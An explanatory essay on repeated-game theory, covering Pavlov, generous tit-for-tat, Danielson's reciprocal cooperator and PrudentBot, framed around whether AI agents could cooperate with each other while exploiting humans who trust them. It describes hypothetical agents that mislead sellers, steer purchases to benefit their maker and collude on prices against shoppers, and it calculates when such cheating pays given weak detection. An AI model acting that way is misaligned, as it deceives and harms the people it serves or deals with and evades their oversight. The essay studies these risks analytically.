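# Could AI agents cooperate with each other while exploiting humans who trust them unconditionally?

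## What does it mean to exploit someone who always cooperates?

Reciprocity is cooperation that depends on how the other side behaves. Biologists and game theorists have long used it to explain why self-interested players help one another. Someone who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason not to cheat now. A partner who never retaliates provides no such reason, and some reciprocal strategies cooperate with partners who can retaliate while cheating those who never will. The same problem arises for AI agents, software systems that negotiate, buy, sell and carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. Developers train such agents partly by rewarding success, and the people who rely on them often do not check what they do. Whether agents could come to cooperate with each other while exploiting those people is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret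 without a definition of exploitation, and game theory has an exact one.

### Two games and five strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The points below go to the player whose choice is listed on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have had by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950; the story about prisoners came later. Ordinary trade has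 the same structure, since each side would like to receive the other's goods and keep its own, but both would rather swap than not trade.

The donation game is a simpler version. A donor may give up c points to give the other player a larger benefit of b points. When both players face that choice, mutual cooperation leaves each with b − c, a lone defector gets b, a lone cooperator loses c, and two defectors get nothing. A player who stops cooperating with a steady cooperator therefore gains only c, while the partner loses b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets b at 5 and c at 1 in its simulations of repeated play, so an exploiter there would gain one point for every five the victim lost.

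Once the same two players meet again and again, each can make its choice depend on what happened before. Five strategies recur throughout the literature:

- AllC, the unconditional cooperator, cooperates whatever the partner does.
- AllD, the unconditional defector, defects whatever the partner does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.
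- Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, and switches after earning 1 or 0.

The last three are reciprocators. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes such strategies as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1). AllC is (1, 1, 1, 1), and it is exploitable because it cooperates whatever happened before.

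### What ten rounds are worth

The case for exploiting AllC rests on arithmetic. The table shows a player's total over ten rounds against each of the five partners.

| Partner | Cooperating every round | Defecting every round | Partner's total when the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| AllD | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Pavlov | 30 | 30 | 5 |

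The best reply to AllC is to defect every time, which earns 50 points instead of 30 for cooperating. Against grim trigger, defecting in the first round earns 5 points, but then at most 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of at most 14. Pavlov goes back to cooperating after every mutual defection, so a constant defector alternates between 5 points and 1 and ends no worse off than a cooperator. Pavlov can also exploit AllC after an accidental defection.

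Exploitation means repeatedly taking the defector's payoff of 5 from a partner who keeps cooperating. A single betrayal at the end does not count, though it can also raise a player's total. A player who knows that round ten is the last can cooperate with grim trigger for nine rounds, defect in the tenth, and score 32.

To collect the 50, a player has to know or guess that the partner will not retaliate. Steady cooperation doesn't reveal this, since AllC, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate for as long as the other side does, but defecting can. Suppose every partner plays either AllC or grim trigger. Compared with steady cooperation, defecting from the start gains 20 points on each AllC partner and loses 16 on each grim trigger, so it raises the player's average score only if more than four partners in nine are AllC. If the partners who retaliate play tit-for-tat instead, the player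 can test for AllC at less risk by defecting once, cooperating in the second round, and seeing what the partner does in that round. An AllC partner will cooperate, and the player can defect from then on for a total of 48. A tit-for-tat partner will defect, and the player can go back to cooperating for a total of 29. The test gains 18 points on each AllC partner and loses one on each tit-for-tat partner, so it is worthwhile once more than one partner in nineteen is AllC, which leaves AllC players much less protected than they are among grim trigger players.

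Tournament programmers have faced this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adaptive Pavlov, a program that Li designed to identify each opponent early and then play the best reply. Li could have told nine familiar strategies apart with three well-chosen moves, but the first was a defection, which would have ended any chance of cooperation with grim trigger. Li instead had the program play tit-for-tat for six rounds, which was safe but gave up the chance to exploit AllC. The program won its tournament because Li had guessed correctly that few AllC players would enter.

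A player who cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate with a partner who retaliates, but also gains more by exploiting AllC. Let γ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. In the donation game, cooperating forever with grim trigger is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ), while defecting is worth b once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is better whenever γ exceeds c/b. If b is 5 and c is 1, any weight above one fifth is enough. Against AllC, permanent defection is worth b/(1 − γ), which is c/(1 − γ) more than cooperation, and this difference grows as γ rises.

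Reciprocators do not necessarily exploit AllC. Tit-for-tat and AllC cooperate in every round, each earning 30 points. An exploiting reciprocator cooperates with its own kind, or with partners who can retaliate, but defects against AllC.

### Selection and training

The arithmetic so far assumes a player who calculates. Evolutionary game theorists drop that assumption and ask which strategies spread when the higher-earning ones multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" here often means cultural change, in which people adopt what works for others. In Nowak's model, each player looks at a randomly chosen role model and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises with the gap between their earnings. At a moderate setting, a role model who is two points ahead is copied about 73% of the time, and one who is two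 points behind about 27%. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random instead, which is the model's version of mutation.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few newcomers using another strategy cannot displace it. Let V(x, y) be what strategy x earns against strategy y. A strategy S is stable if, for every rival M, either V(S, S) is greater than V(M, S), or the two are equal and V(S, M) is greater than V(M, M). The first comparison matters most because almost every meeting in a population of S players is with another S, so a stable strategy has to do well against itself.

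AllC fails the stability test because its players earn 30 from each other, while an AllD newcomer earns 50 from them. AllD resists AllC and tit-for-tat because its players earn 10 from each other, while a tit-for-tat newcomer earns 9 and an AllC newcomer earns nothing. Tit-for-tat resists AllD because its players earn 30 from each other, while an AllD newcomer earns 14. It cannot keep out AllC, because every pairing of the two pays 30 and both conditions for stability end in a tie. AllC players can therefore accumulate in a tit-for-tat population by chance. In Nowak's simulations, cooperative populations typically collapse in this way, as drift makes the reciprocators too lenient. Claims of stability in repeated games hold only for a stated list of rivals. If any strategy may enter, none passes the test, because some newcomer will always behave exactly like the residents while everyone is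 cooperating.

Some of this may carry over to trained AI systems, because reinforcement learning, a common training method, resembles evolution. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as selection among the computations inside a single network, where those that lead to rewarded actions gain influence over later behaviour. Geng and colleagues show that evolution and reinforcement learning also follow equations of nearly the same form, in which whatever does better than average grows. The quantity that grows is a strategy's share of a population in evolution, and the probability that one learner takes a given action in reinforcement learning.

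That change of scale alters the results. Geng and colleagues analysed two learners who play the donation game repeatedly and remember one round. Grim trigger and Pavlov can each be stable when both learners use them, but tit-for-tat cannot. A patient learner facing tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating (AllC), because answering an accidental defection only prolongs the retaliation. AllC is not stable either, however patient the learners are. It became stable only in a different game, where any defection degraded a shared environment and lowered the benefits available in the next round, which deterred defection without any need for retaliation.

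The AI systems people use differ from the formal models in two more ways. In the formal models the reward is the game's payoff, whereas a developer can reward anything, including treating a partner fairly when the partner would not have noticed being cheated. Language models also do not start from random behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model first learns to predict human writing, and so to simulate the many kinds of people who appear in it. Developers then refine one character, the assistant. The paper calls the whole process "quite unlike biological evolution". According to the paper, training that rewards an action also makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would take it. Human writing includes many swindlers and many people who would never cheat someone who trusted them, so the payoff from exploiting AllC puts pressure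 on such a model but does not determine how it ends up behaving.

### Three people who might be doing the trusting

The games have two players with the same choices, but a deployed AI agent usually has at least three kinds of people around it, and each kind can trust it in a different way.

An AI agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight gives it instructions, a budget and perhaps a password before it acts. The closest model is the trust game, in which a first player hands over a sum, the sum triples, and the second player decides how much to give back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that "trusting" properly describes only the first player's move. A defecting agent would keep too much of the surplus, for instance by steering the booking to an airline that pays the agent's maker a commission. The gain may go to the company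 that built the agent rather than to the agent itself, or it may be only a higher score in training.

The person on the other side of a deal most closely resembles the partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose someone selling a car to a dealer's AI purchasing agent describes the car's faults honestly and believes what the agent says. The agent defects if it misleads the seller, and the dealer keeps the money gained. The seller may deal with the agent only once, so the agent lacks the incentive to cooperate that comes from expecting to meet again. But the agent may deal with thousands of sellers, so it can keep exploiting trust even if it cheats each person only once.

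A bystander makes no move in the agents' game but can still lose from its outcome. Price setting by two rival firms is a standard example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping prices high is cooperation and cutting them is defection. If two shops' pricing agents learn to cooperate, both earn 3 points every round, while shoppers pay higher prices. The payoff table leaves out the shoppers' loss, so whether a finding that AI agents cooperate well is good news depends on who else is affected.

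### How far a user resembles AllC

AllC is an idealisation, and only experiments can show how closely people match it when they deal with AI. In theory, ordinary users resemble it in two ways. AllC ignores the past, and a user who never reviews an agent's work doesn't know how it has behaved before. AllC also never retaliates, and many users can't retaliate from one task to the next. For example, a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same whether the agent's last purchase was good or bad.

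A user can leave, however. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, either player may refuse to play, and both then receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, an agent that cheats in the first round and loses the user for good earns 5 in that round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 23, compared with 30 for dealing honestly throughout. Batali and Kitcher studied a similar strategy called Discriminating Altruist, which cooperates with anyone who has never defected against it and refuses to play with anyone who has. In their model, populations limited to five simple strategies spent most of their time in high cooperation, though the encyclopedia advises caution about generalizing that result.

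The threat of leaving deters exploitation only if the user notices the exploitation. Suppose a user has a fixed probability of spotting each defection and leaves after spotting one. With the payoffs above, an agent that always defects can expect about 26 points over ten rounds if the user catches half its defections, and about 39.5 if the user catches one in ten. Always defecting earns more than always cooperating if the user catches fewer than about 29% of defections. The threat of leaving is also weaker when users are easy to replace. An agent that defects against a new trusting person each round collects 50 points, the same as it would from one AllC player who stayed for all ten rounds.

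Complaining can fix the second weakness, because a warning may reach the next user before the agent does. Suing changes the payoffs by taking back the gain. Both require the user to notice the harm, and both depend on someone outside the game, either a public that listens or a court that enforces its rulings. When losses are small and spread over many people, no one has much reason to complain or sue. A shopper facing two cooperating price-setters is in the worst position, because both shops charge the same and no single price looks like a defection.

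## Why would evolution favour reciprocators that exploit the naive?

An exploiting reciprocator earns more from AllC players than tit-for-tat does, and that alone could help it spread. In evolutionary models, exploiting AllC players also protects cooperation among the reciprocators by keeping AllC numbers down. If the reciprocators cooperate with AllC players instead, those players can multiply until there are enough of them for AllD to invade.

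### How AllC players let defectors in

Suppose 100 tit-for-tat players meet in pairs for ten rounds and never make a mistake. If one switches to AllC, which always cooperates, both players still score 30 points in every game, so the number of AllC players then rises and falls by luck. Brembs (1996) calls this a "random walk" in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of research on the repeated game.

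Most of these walks end with AllC dying out. But a single AllC player has about a 1 in 45 chance of multiplying to 45 players before that happens, and mutation keeps producing new AllC players.

A group of that size is large enough for AllD to invade. An AllD newcomer earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each AllC player. If AllC makes up a share x of the population, the newcomer averages 14(1 − x) + 50x, or 14 + 36x. The residents average 30 against each other, so AllD outscores them once x exceeds 16/36, about 44%. In longer games the threshold rises towards one half, because the 5 points that AllD takes from a tit-for-tat player in the first round become a smaller share of the total score.

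AllC players suffer most from the invasion, since they earn nothing from AllD while tit-for-tat players earn 9. As they disappear, AllD runs out of easy victims. If only AllD and tit-for-tat remain, tit-for-tat does better wherever it makes up more than one player in 17, so cooperation can recover. Because tit-for-tat earns more against AllD, even a few AllD players give it an edge over AllC, so AllC drifts upward most easily when there are no defectors.

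Mistakes give AllC an advantage over tit-for-tat. When one tit-for-tat player defects by accident against another, the two keep retaliating until another mistake stops them. Over a long game with rare mistakes, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round. An AllC player in the same population averages about 3 because it never retaliates. AllC then spreads because it earns more, whereas without mistakes it could spread only by chance.

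Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, simulated this with 100 players who made mistakes 1% of the time. The players could use AllC (always cooperate), AllD (always defect), tit-for-tat or its reverse, which cooperates only after the partner has defected. The population tended to move from AllD to tit-for-tat, then to AllC, and back to AllD. With the cost of cooperating at 60% of the benefit, it spent 61.9% of the time at AllD, 27.3% at tit-for-tat and only 4.1% at AllC. AllD lasted longest because it takes two tit-for-tat players to gain an advantage among defectors, whereas a lone AllC player has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, and a lone AllD player has one among AllC players.

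### How Pavlov keeps AllC out

Pavlov breaks this cycle by exploiting unconditional cooperators (AllC). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, credited its success in their simulations to two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits AllC, which would otherwise undermine the population by letting defectors invade.

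Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector earns 5 and repeats the move, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the accident.

The same rule has a very different result against AllC. A Pavlov player that defects by accident earns 5, so it defects again, while the AllC player goes on cooperating. This continues until one of them makes another mistake. If the Pavlov player cooperates by accident, it earns 3 and keeps cooperating. If the AllC player defects by accident, both earn 1 and the Pavlov player switches back to cooperating. An accidental defection by the AllC player can also start the exploitation. If it happens while both are cooperating, the Pavlov player earns 0 and switches to defection, then keeps defecting because the AllC player has gone back to cooperating.

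A mistake by either player therefore moves the pair from cooperation to exploitation or back again, and over a long game the pair spends about half its time in each. Pavlov averages 4 points a round, halfway between 3 and 5, while AllC averages 1.5.

The table gives the average score per round for the player listed on the left, in a very long game with rare mistakes. It also includes generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives a defection one time in three.

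| Player | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| AllD | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pavlov | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Pavlov players score 3 against each other, while an AllC newcomer scores 1.5 against them, so AllC cannot spread by drift. Exploitation adds little to a Pavlov population's score, because hardly any AllC players survive to be exploited. Its main benefit is to leave no AllC players for an arriving AllD player to exploit.

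Brembs describes how Nowak and Sigmund tested this. They ran 40 simulations, each starting with players who cooperated half the time regardless of what had happened before. About once every hundred generations, a small group with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating entered the population. More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to Pavlov. In one run, defectors dominated until a strategy like tit-for-tat invaded at about generation 92,000. Generous tit-for-tat replaced it, even more forgiving strategies followed, and defectors took over again. Tit-for-tat then returned, but this time it gave way to a Pavlov-like strategy that lasted until generation ten million. After defecting against a cooperator, that strategy cooperated in the next round only 0.7% of the time.

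However, Pavlov starts exploiting AllC only after one of them makes a mistake. Until then, the two cooperate. If each player errs in 1% of its moves, only about 18% of ten-round games contain a mistake, so the figures of 4 and 1.5 apply to long relationships. Programs that can read a partner's source code, such as PrudentBot, can identify AllC without waiting for a mistake.

Pavlov never chooses to defect first, yet one accidental defection is enough to start it exploiting AllC. This complicates a common way of describing strategies. Game theorists call a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) says that nice strategies therefore never seek to exploit the other player.

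Pavlov is also weak against AllD because it keeps going back to cooperation. An AllD player averages 3 points a round against it, exactly what Pavlov players earn from each other. Brembs notes that Pavlov becomes stable against AllD if its players cooperate after mutual defection 99.5% of the time instead of always. With this change, Pavlov still exploits AllC.

### Do people play like Pavlov?

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tried to answer this question in a 1996 laboratory experiment. Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, part of a textbook by biologist Jaroslav Flegr, describes the design. The players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who knew nothing of the theory and played for money. They played two versions of the repeated game. In one, both players revealed their choices at the same time, and in the other,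 they took turns going first.

After defecting against a partner who cooperated, a student playing generous tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, while one playing Pavlov would defect again, so this move helped show which strategy a student was using. About 30% of the students nearly always cooperated and about 70% nearly always defected. Both groups also behaved much as expected from their strategies after the other three outcomes.

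Wedekind and Milinski found that the Pavlov-like students exploited cooperators more readily than the simple Pavlov strategy would, and lost less to defectors. Both differences make sense if the students remembered more than one round, as they did according to Flegr. Unlike Pavlov, a student who remembers several rounds can notice that a partner never retaliates, and can stop offering cooperation to a partner who never returns it.

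Later evidence makes it doubtful that most people play this way. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player, none of them Pavlov. One type almost always defected. The other two usually kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, but they kept defecting after mutual defection, where Pavlov would switch to cooperating. After defecting against a cooperator, they sometimes defected again. That leaves room for some exploitation, though much less than the 1996 experiment suggests. The 12 experiments are also a better guide to people in general than the 1996 experiment, which tested 58 students at one university.

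### The case for generosity

Pavlov is only one of many strategies that could evolve, and in a large body of theory, evolution favours strategies that do not exploit AllC players. Much of this theory builds on a 2012 paper by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed that a player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does, through its choice of its four probabilities of cooperating.

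Some of these strategies are extortionate. In a donation game where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives 3 to its partner, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points a round and mutual defection earns nothing. An extortioner can ensure that it earns twice as much as its partner. Against AllC, it does this by cooperating in five rounds out of seven, which earns it about 2.29 points a round and AllC about 1.14. But when two such extortioners meet, each must earn twice what the other earns, so both earn zero. Extortion therefore works badly when a whole population uses it. Pavlov avoids this problem because it cooperates with other Pavlov players.

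Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that fix the relationship the other way round. A generous player in their sense measures both scores against the 2 points that full cooperation would pay. If the partner ends up some distance below 2, the generous player ends up further below. The number χ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much further:

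2 − partner's score = χ × (2 − own score)

Against AllC, a generous player can satisfy this equation only by cooperating in every round. Against AllD, a generous player with a χ of 0.6 cooperates in about 22% of rounds and loses 0.22 points. AllD earns 0.67 points, far less than the 2 points that generous players earn from each other.

Stewart and Plotkin proved that if χ is high enough (about 0.51 or more in a population of 100), these strategies resist every possible newcomer, meaning that none takes over more often than chance alone would allow. They then ran simulations in which any strategy with a one-round memory could appear. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as chance would predict. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players were almost absent.

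The figure of 100 is the time a population spends near generous strategies relative to their share of all possible strategies, so it does not mean that generous players were in the majority. Stewart and Plotkin also found that evolution strongly favoured strategies close to Pavlov, although Pavlov itself fails their test of resistance and they identified a strategy that can displace it. Their results show that reciprocators can succeed without exploiting AllC, but not that reciprocators that do exploit it die out.

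Generosity also leaves the drift problem unsolved. AllC and generous tit-for-tat each earn 3 a round against themselves and against each other, so AllC can still multiply by luck. Forgiveness also lowers the share of AllC players at which AllD can invade. With the averages in the table, an AllD newcomer earns 2.33 from generous players and 5 from AllC players, so it earns more than the residents once a quarter of them play AllC. In a long game among tit-for-tat players who made no mistakes, half the residents would have to play AllC. Baek and colleagues likewise found that generous populations resisted AllD until strategies close to AllC had drifted in.

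The best evidence that generosity earns more than extortion against people comes from a laboratory experiment. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched human participants with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous players did. People who faced extortion refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the extortioner's more. They could do this because they noticed the unfairness and had a way to respond to it, whereas an AllC player cooperates no matter how it is treated.

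### What tips the balance

Pavlov's advantage over generous tit-for-tat depends on who else is playing. The two earn the same from each other and from their own kind. Pavlov earns 1 point a round more than generous tit-for-tat from an AllC partner and about 0.17 less from an AllD partner. If no other strategies are present, Pavlov does better unless defectors outnumber AllC players by more than six to one. A steady supply of naive players or a shortage of defectors therefore favours exploitation. Adding tit-for-tat players favours generous tit-for-tat, because Pavlov gets stuck in long cycles of defection with them and generous tit-for-tat does not.

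To exploit AllC and still cooperate with its own kind, Pavlov also has to remember its own last move, because it must respond differently to a partner's cooperation depending on whether it has just cooperated or defected itself. A player that remembers only the partner's last move cannot do that. If it answers cooperation with cooperation, it soon goes back to cooperating with AllC as well.

The cost of cooperating also affects which strategies do well. When Baek and colleagues limited players to remembering their partner's last move, weak selection favoured a generous strategy only if the cost was below about 25% of the benefit. When players could also remember their own last move, it favoured a variant of Pavlov up to about 45%. At costs between these two thresholds, reciprocators that exploit AllC can support cooperation where generous ones do poorly.

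Pavlov fails against AllD once the cost of cooperating, c, exceeds half the benefit, b. An AllD player collects b from a Pavlov partner every other round, or b/2 on average, while Pavlov players earn b − c from each other. In a simulation by Baek and colleagues that allowed all 16 fixed rules with a one-round memory, the population spent 26.0% of its time at Pavlov and 10.9% at AllD when the cost was a fifth of the benefit. When the cost was three fifths of the benefit, it spent 7.8% at Pavlov and 26.6% at AllD.

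A less forgiving version of Pavlov can keep AllD from invading even then. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 3, it has to return to cooperation after fewer than two thirds of mutual defections. This version still exploits AllC, but two players using it recover more slowly from mistakes. Baek and colleagues found that players who return to cooperation faster can therefore invade, but are easier for AllD to exploit.

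Whether players move simultaneously or take turns may matter most outside the laboratory. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* points out that simultaneous exchange is unlikely or impossible in many real cases, such as people asking for favours or vampire bats sharing blood. Pavlov does badly when players take turns. Suppose two Pavlov players, Ann and Bob, are alternately helping each other when Ann accidentally fails to help. Bob, who helped and got nothing back, refuses on his next turn. Ann has now refused and been refused, so she switches to helping. Bob has just refused and received help, so he refuses again. From then on, each helps on only one turn in three until another mistake restores cooperation.

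Generous tit-for-tat players end such a quarrel as soon as one of them forgives a refusal. In theory, generosity is therefore favoured when players alternate, while Pavlov has its best chance when they move simultaneously. Wedekind and Milinski found that generous students in Bern did better when moves alternated and Pavlov-like students did better when moves were simultaneous, but each group kept its own strategy in both games.

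## What changes when agents can recognise one another?

Pavlov starts exploiting AllC only after one of them makes a mistake. But an agent that knows in advance how its partner makes decisions can defect against an unconditional cooperator the first time they meet, even if they will never meet again, and still cooperate with agents like itself.

### The reciprocal cooperator

The philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson disagreed about whether such an agent would be rational or monstrous. Gauthier wanted to show that morality can benefit even people who care only about their own interests. He imagined two players who meet only once, but can each tell beforehand how the other is disposed to act. His constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers earn 3 points each, while two players who simply pursue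 the higher payoff earn 1 each.

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson turned such players into computer programs and entered them in tournaments. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps explained in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) that Danielson thought Gauthier's reasoning had a gap, because a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate regardless. Danielson therefore proposed the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with partners whose own cooperation is conditional.

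The table shows what the player on the left earns in a single meeting when both players know each other's strategy.

| Player | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against constrained maximiser | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AllD | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The constrained maximiser and the reciprocal cooperator differ only in how they treat AllC. The reciprocal cooperator scores 5 points against AllC instead of 3, and gives up nothing elsewhere. Philipps compares a merchant who sells to everybody at a fair price, as a constrained maximiser would, with one who sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

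Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson titled a chapter of his book "A Moral Monster?", and his defence, as Philipps reports it, was evolutionary. Constrained maximisers support each other, but they also support AllC players, and AllD players survive by exploiting those. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the AllC players, leaving AllD players with no one to exploit.

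The scores in the table support this. Among constrained maximisers or tit-for-tat players, AllC players can multiply by chance, and AllD can invade once AllC players make up more than half the population. Among reciprocal cooperators, an AllC player earns nothing and soon disappears. Nowak and Sigmund explained Pavlov's success in the same way, but a reciprocal cooperator, unlike Pavlov, can start exploiting AllC players without an accident.

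A few reciprocal cooperators are enough to have this effect. If they make up a tenth of a population of constrained maximisers, an AllC newcomer averages 2.7 points while the residents average 3. But once the AllC players have gone, reciprocal cooperators and constrained maximisers earn the same, so the exploiters have no scoring advantage to keep them common.

Philipps rejected the defence. He compared it to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and said that a state following the same logic might get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. He concluded that Danielson had failed to derive morality from rationality, but he took the argument seriously because people keep using it in law and politics. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, defended usury by arguing that moneylenders shake people out of their sluggishness and make them look after themselves.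 This persuaded German liberals to end criminal punishment for usury. The criminal code of 1871 at first left the offence out, but it soon returned.

Philipps's comparison is harsher than the model requires. When strategies spread by imitation, an AllC player can "disappear" by learning to be more careful, without dying. Even so, the defence explains only why exploitation helps the surviving cooperators, and doesn't address Gauthier's complaint about what happens to the people they exploit along the way.

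Danielson didn't settle on one rule for all occasions. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of his book, quotes him as saying that a player's advantage lies in "the manner in which he chooses these principles". Danielson later simulated populations in which different kinds of reciprocator competed (*Competition among cooperators*, 2002). Some populations developed hierarchies because cooperators exploited fellow cooperators. So AllC players may not be the only ones at risk from a more demanding reciprocator.

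### Programs that read each other's code

When two players know each other's strategies, each has to work out what the other will do while the other is working out the same thing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem for computer programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma, where each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. AllC and AllD become CooperateBot and DefectBot, programs that ignore the code they receive.

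Earlier researchers had already found a program, CliqueBot, that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No partner can exploit it, but two CliqueBots written slightly differently will defect against each other. A program could instead run its partner's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

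FairBot instead searches Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By the theorem, if a system can prove that "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of P would show each FairBot that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate, making P true. The system can prove this by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate. The argument also works if the programs are in different languages, or if they check only proofs below some length, as long as that limit is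 large enough.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot too, because that proof is trivial. It behaves like Gauthier's constrained maximiser and earns 3 points where it could have had 5. To collect the 5, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which behaves like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if it finds proofs of two things:

- The partner cooperates with PrudentBot. This proof has to be in Peano arithmetic.
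- The partner defects against DefectBot. This proof may also use the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

PrudentBot avoids being exploited by proving that its partner will cooperate. If it can also prove that the partner defects against DefectBot, that shows the partner's cooperation depends on whom it is dealing with.

| Partner | Cooperates with PrudentBot? | Defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's choice |
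|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defect |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defect |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |

The extra assumption matters for the last two rows. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot show that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot can assume consistency, it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate if each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem guarantees those proofs, as it does for two FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason, since it also defects against DefectBot.

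Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot needs to check how its partner treats a third party. A program might instead judge partners only by whether they provably cooperate with it. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it. It cannot tell them apart, so it must cooperate with both.

A partner that checks before it cooperates is much harder to exploit. Suppose a stricter version of PrudentBot refused to cooperate with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot. It would defect against FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect as well. Both would earn 1 point instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

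Other programs can also penalise exploitation. Barasz and colleagues found that for any two programs of this general type that behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, a "guardian" program could cooperate only if it finds proof that its partner cooperates with both it and CooperateBot. It would cooperate with FairBot, which would earn 3 points, and defect against PrudentBot, which would earn 1. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot would gain 2 points on each CooperateBot it met and lose 2 on each guardian, so exploitation would raise its score only if CooperateBots outnumbered guardians.

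### Is it right to defect against CooperateBot?

Some game theorists regard exploitation as part of playing well. Barasz and colleagues quote Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that rational behaviour should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". They consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a waste and defend this view with a deliberately silly example.

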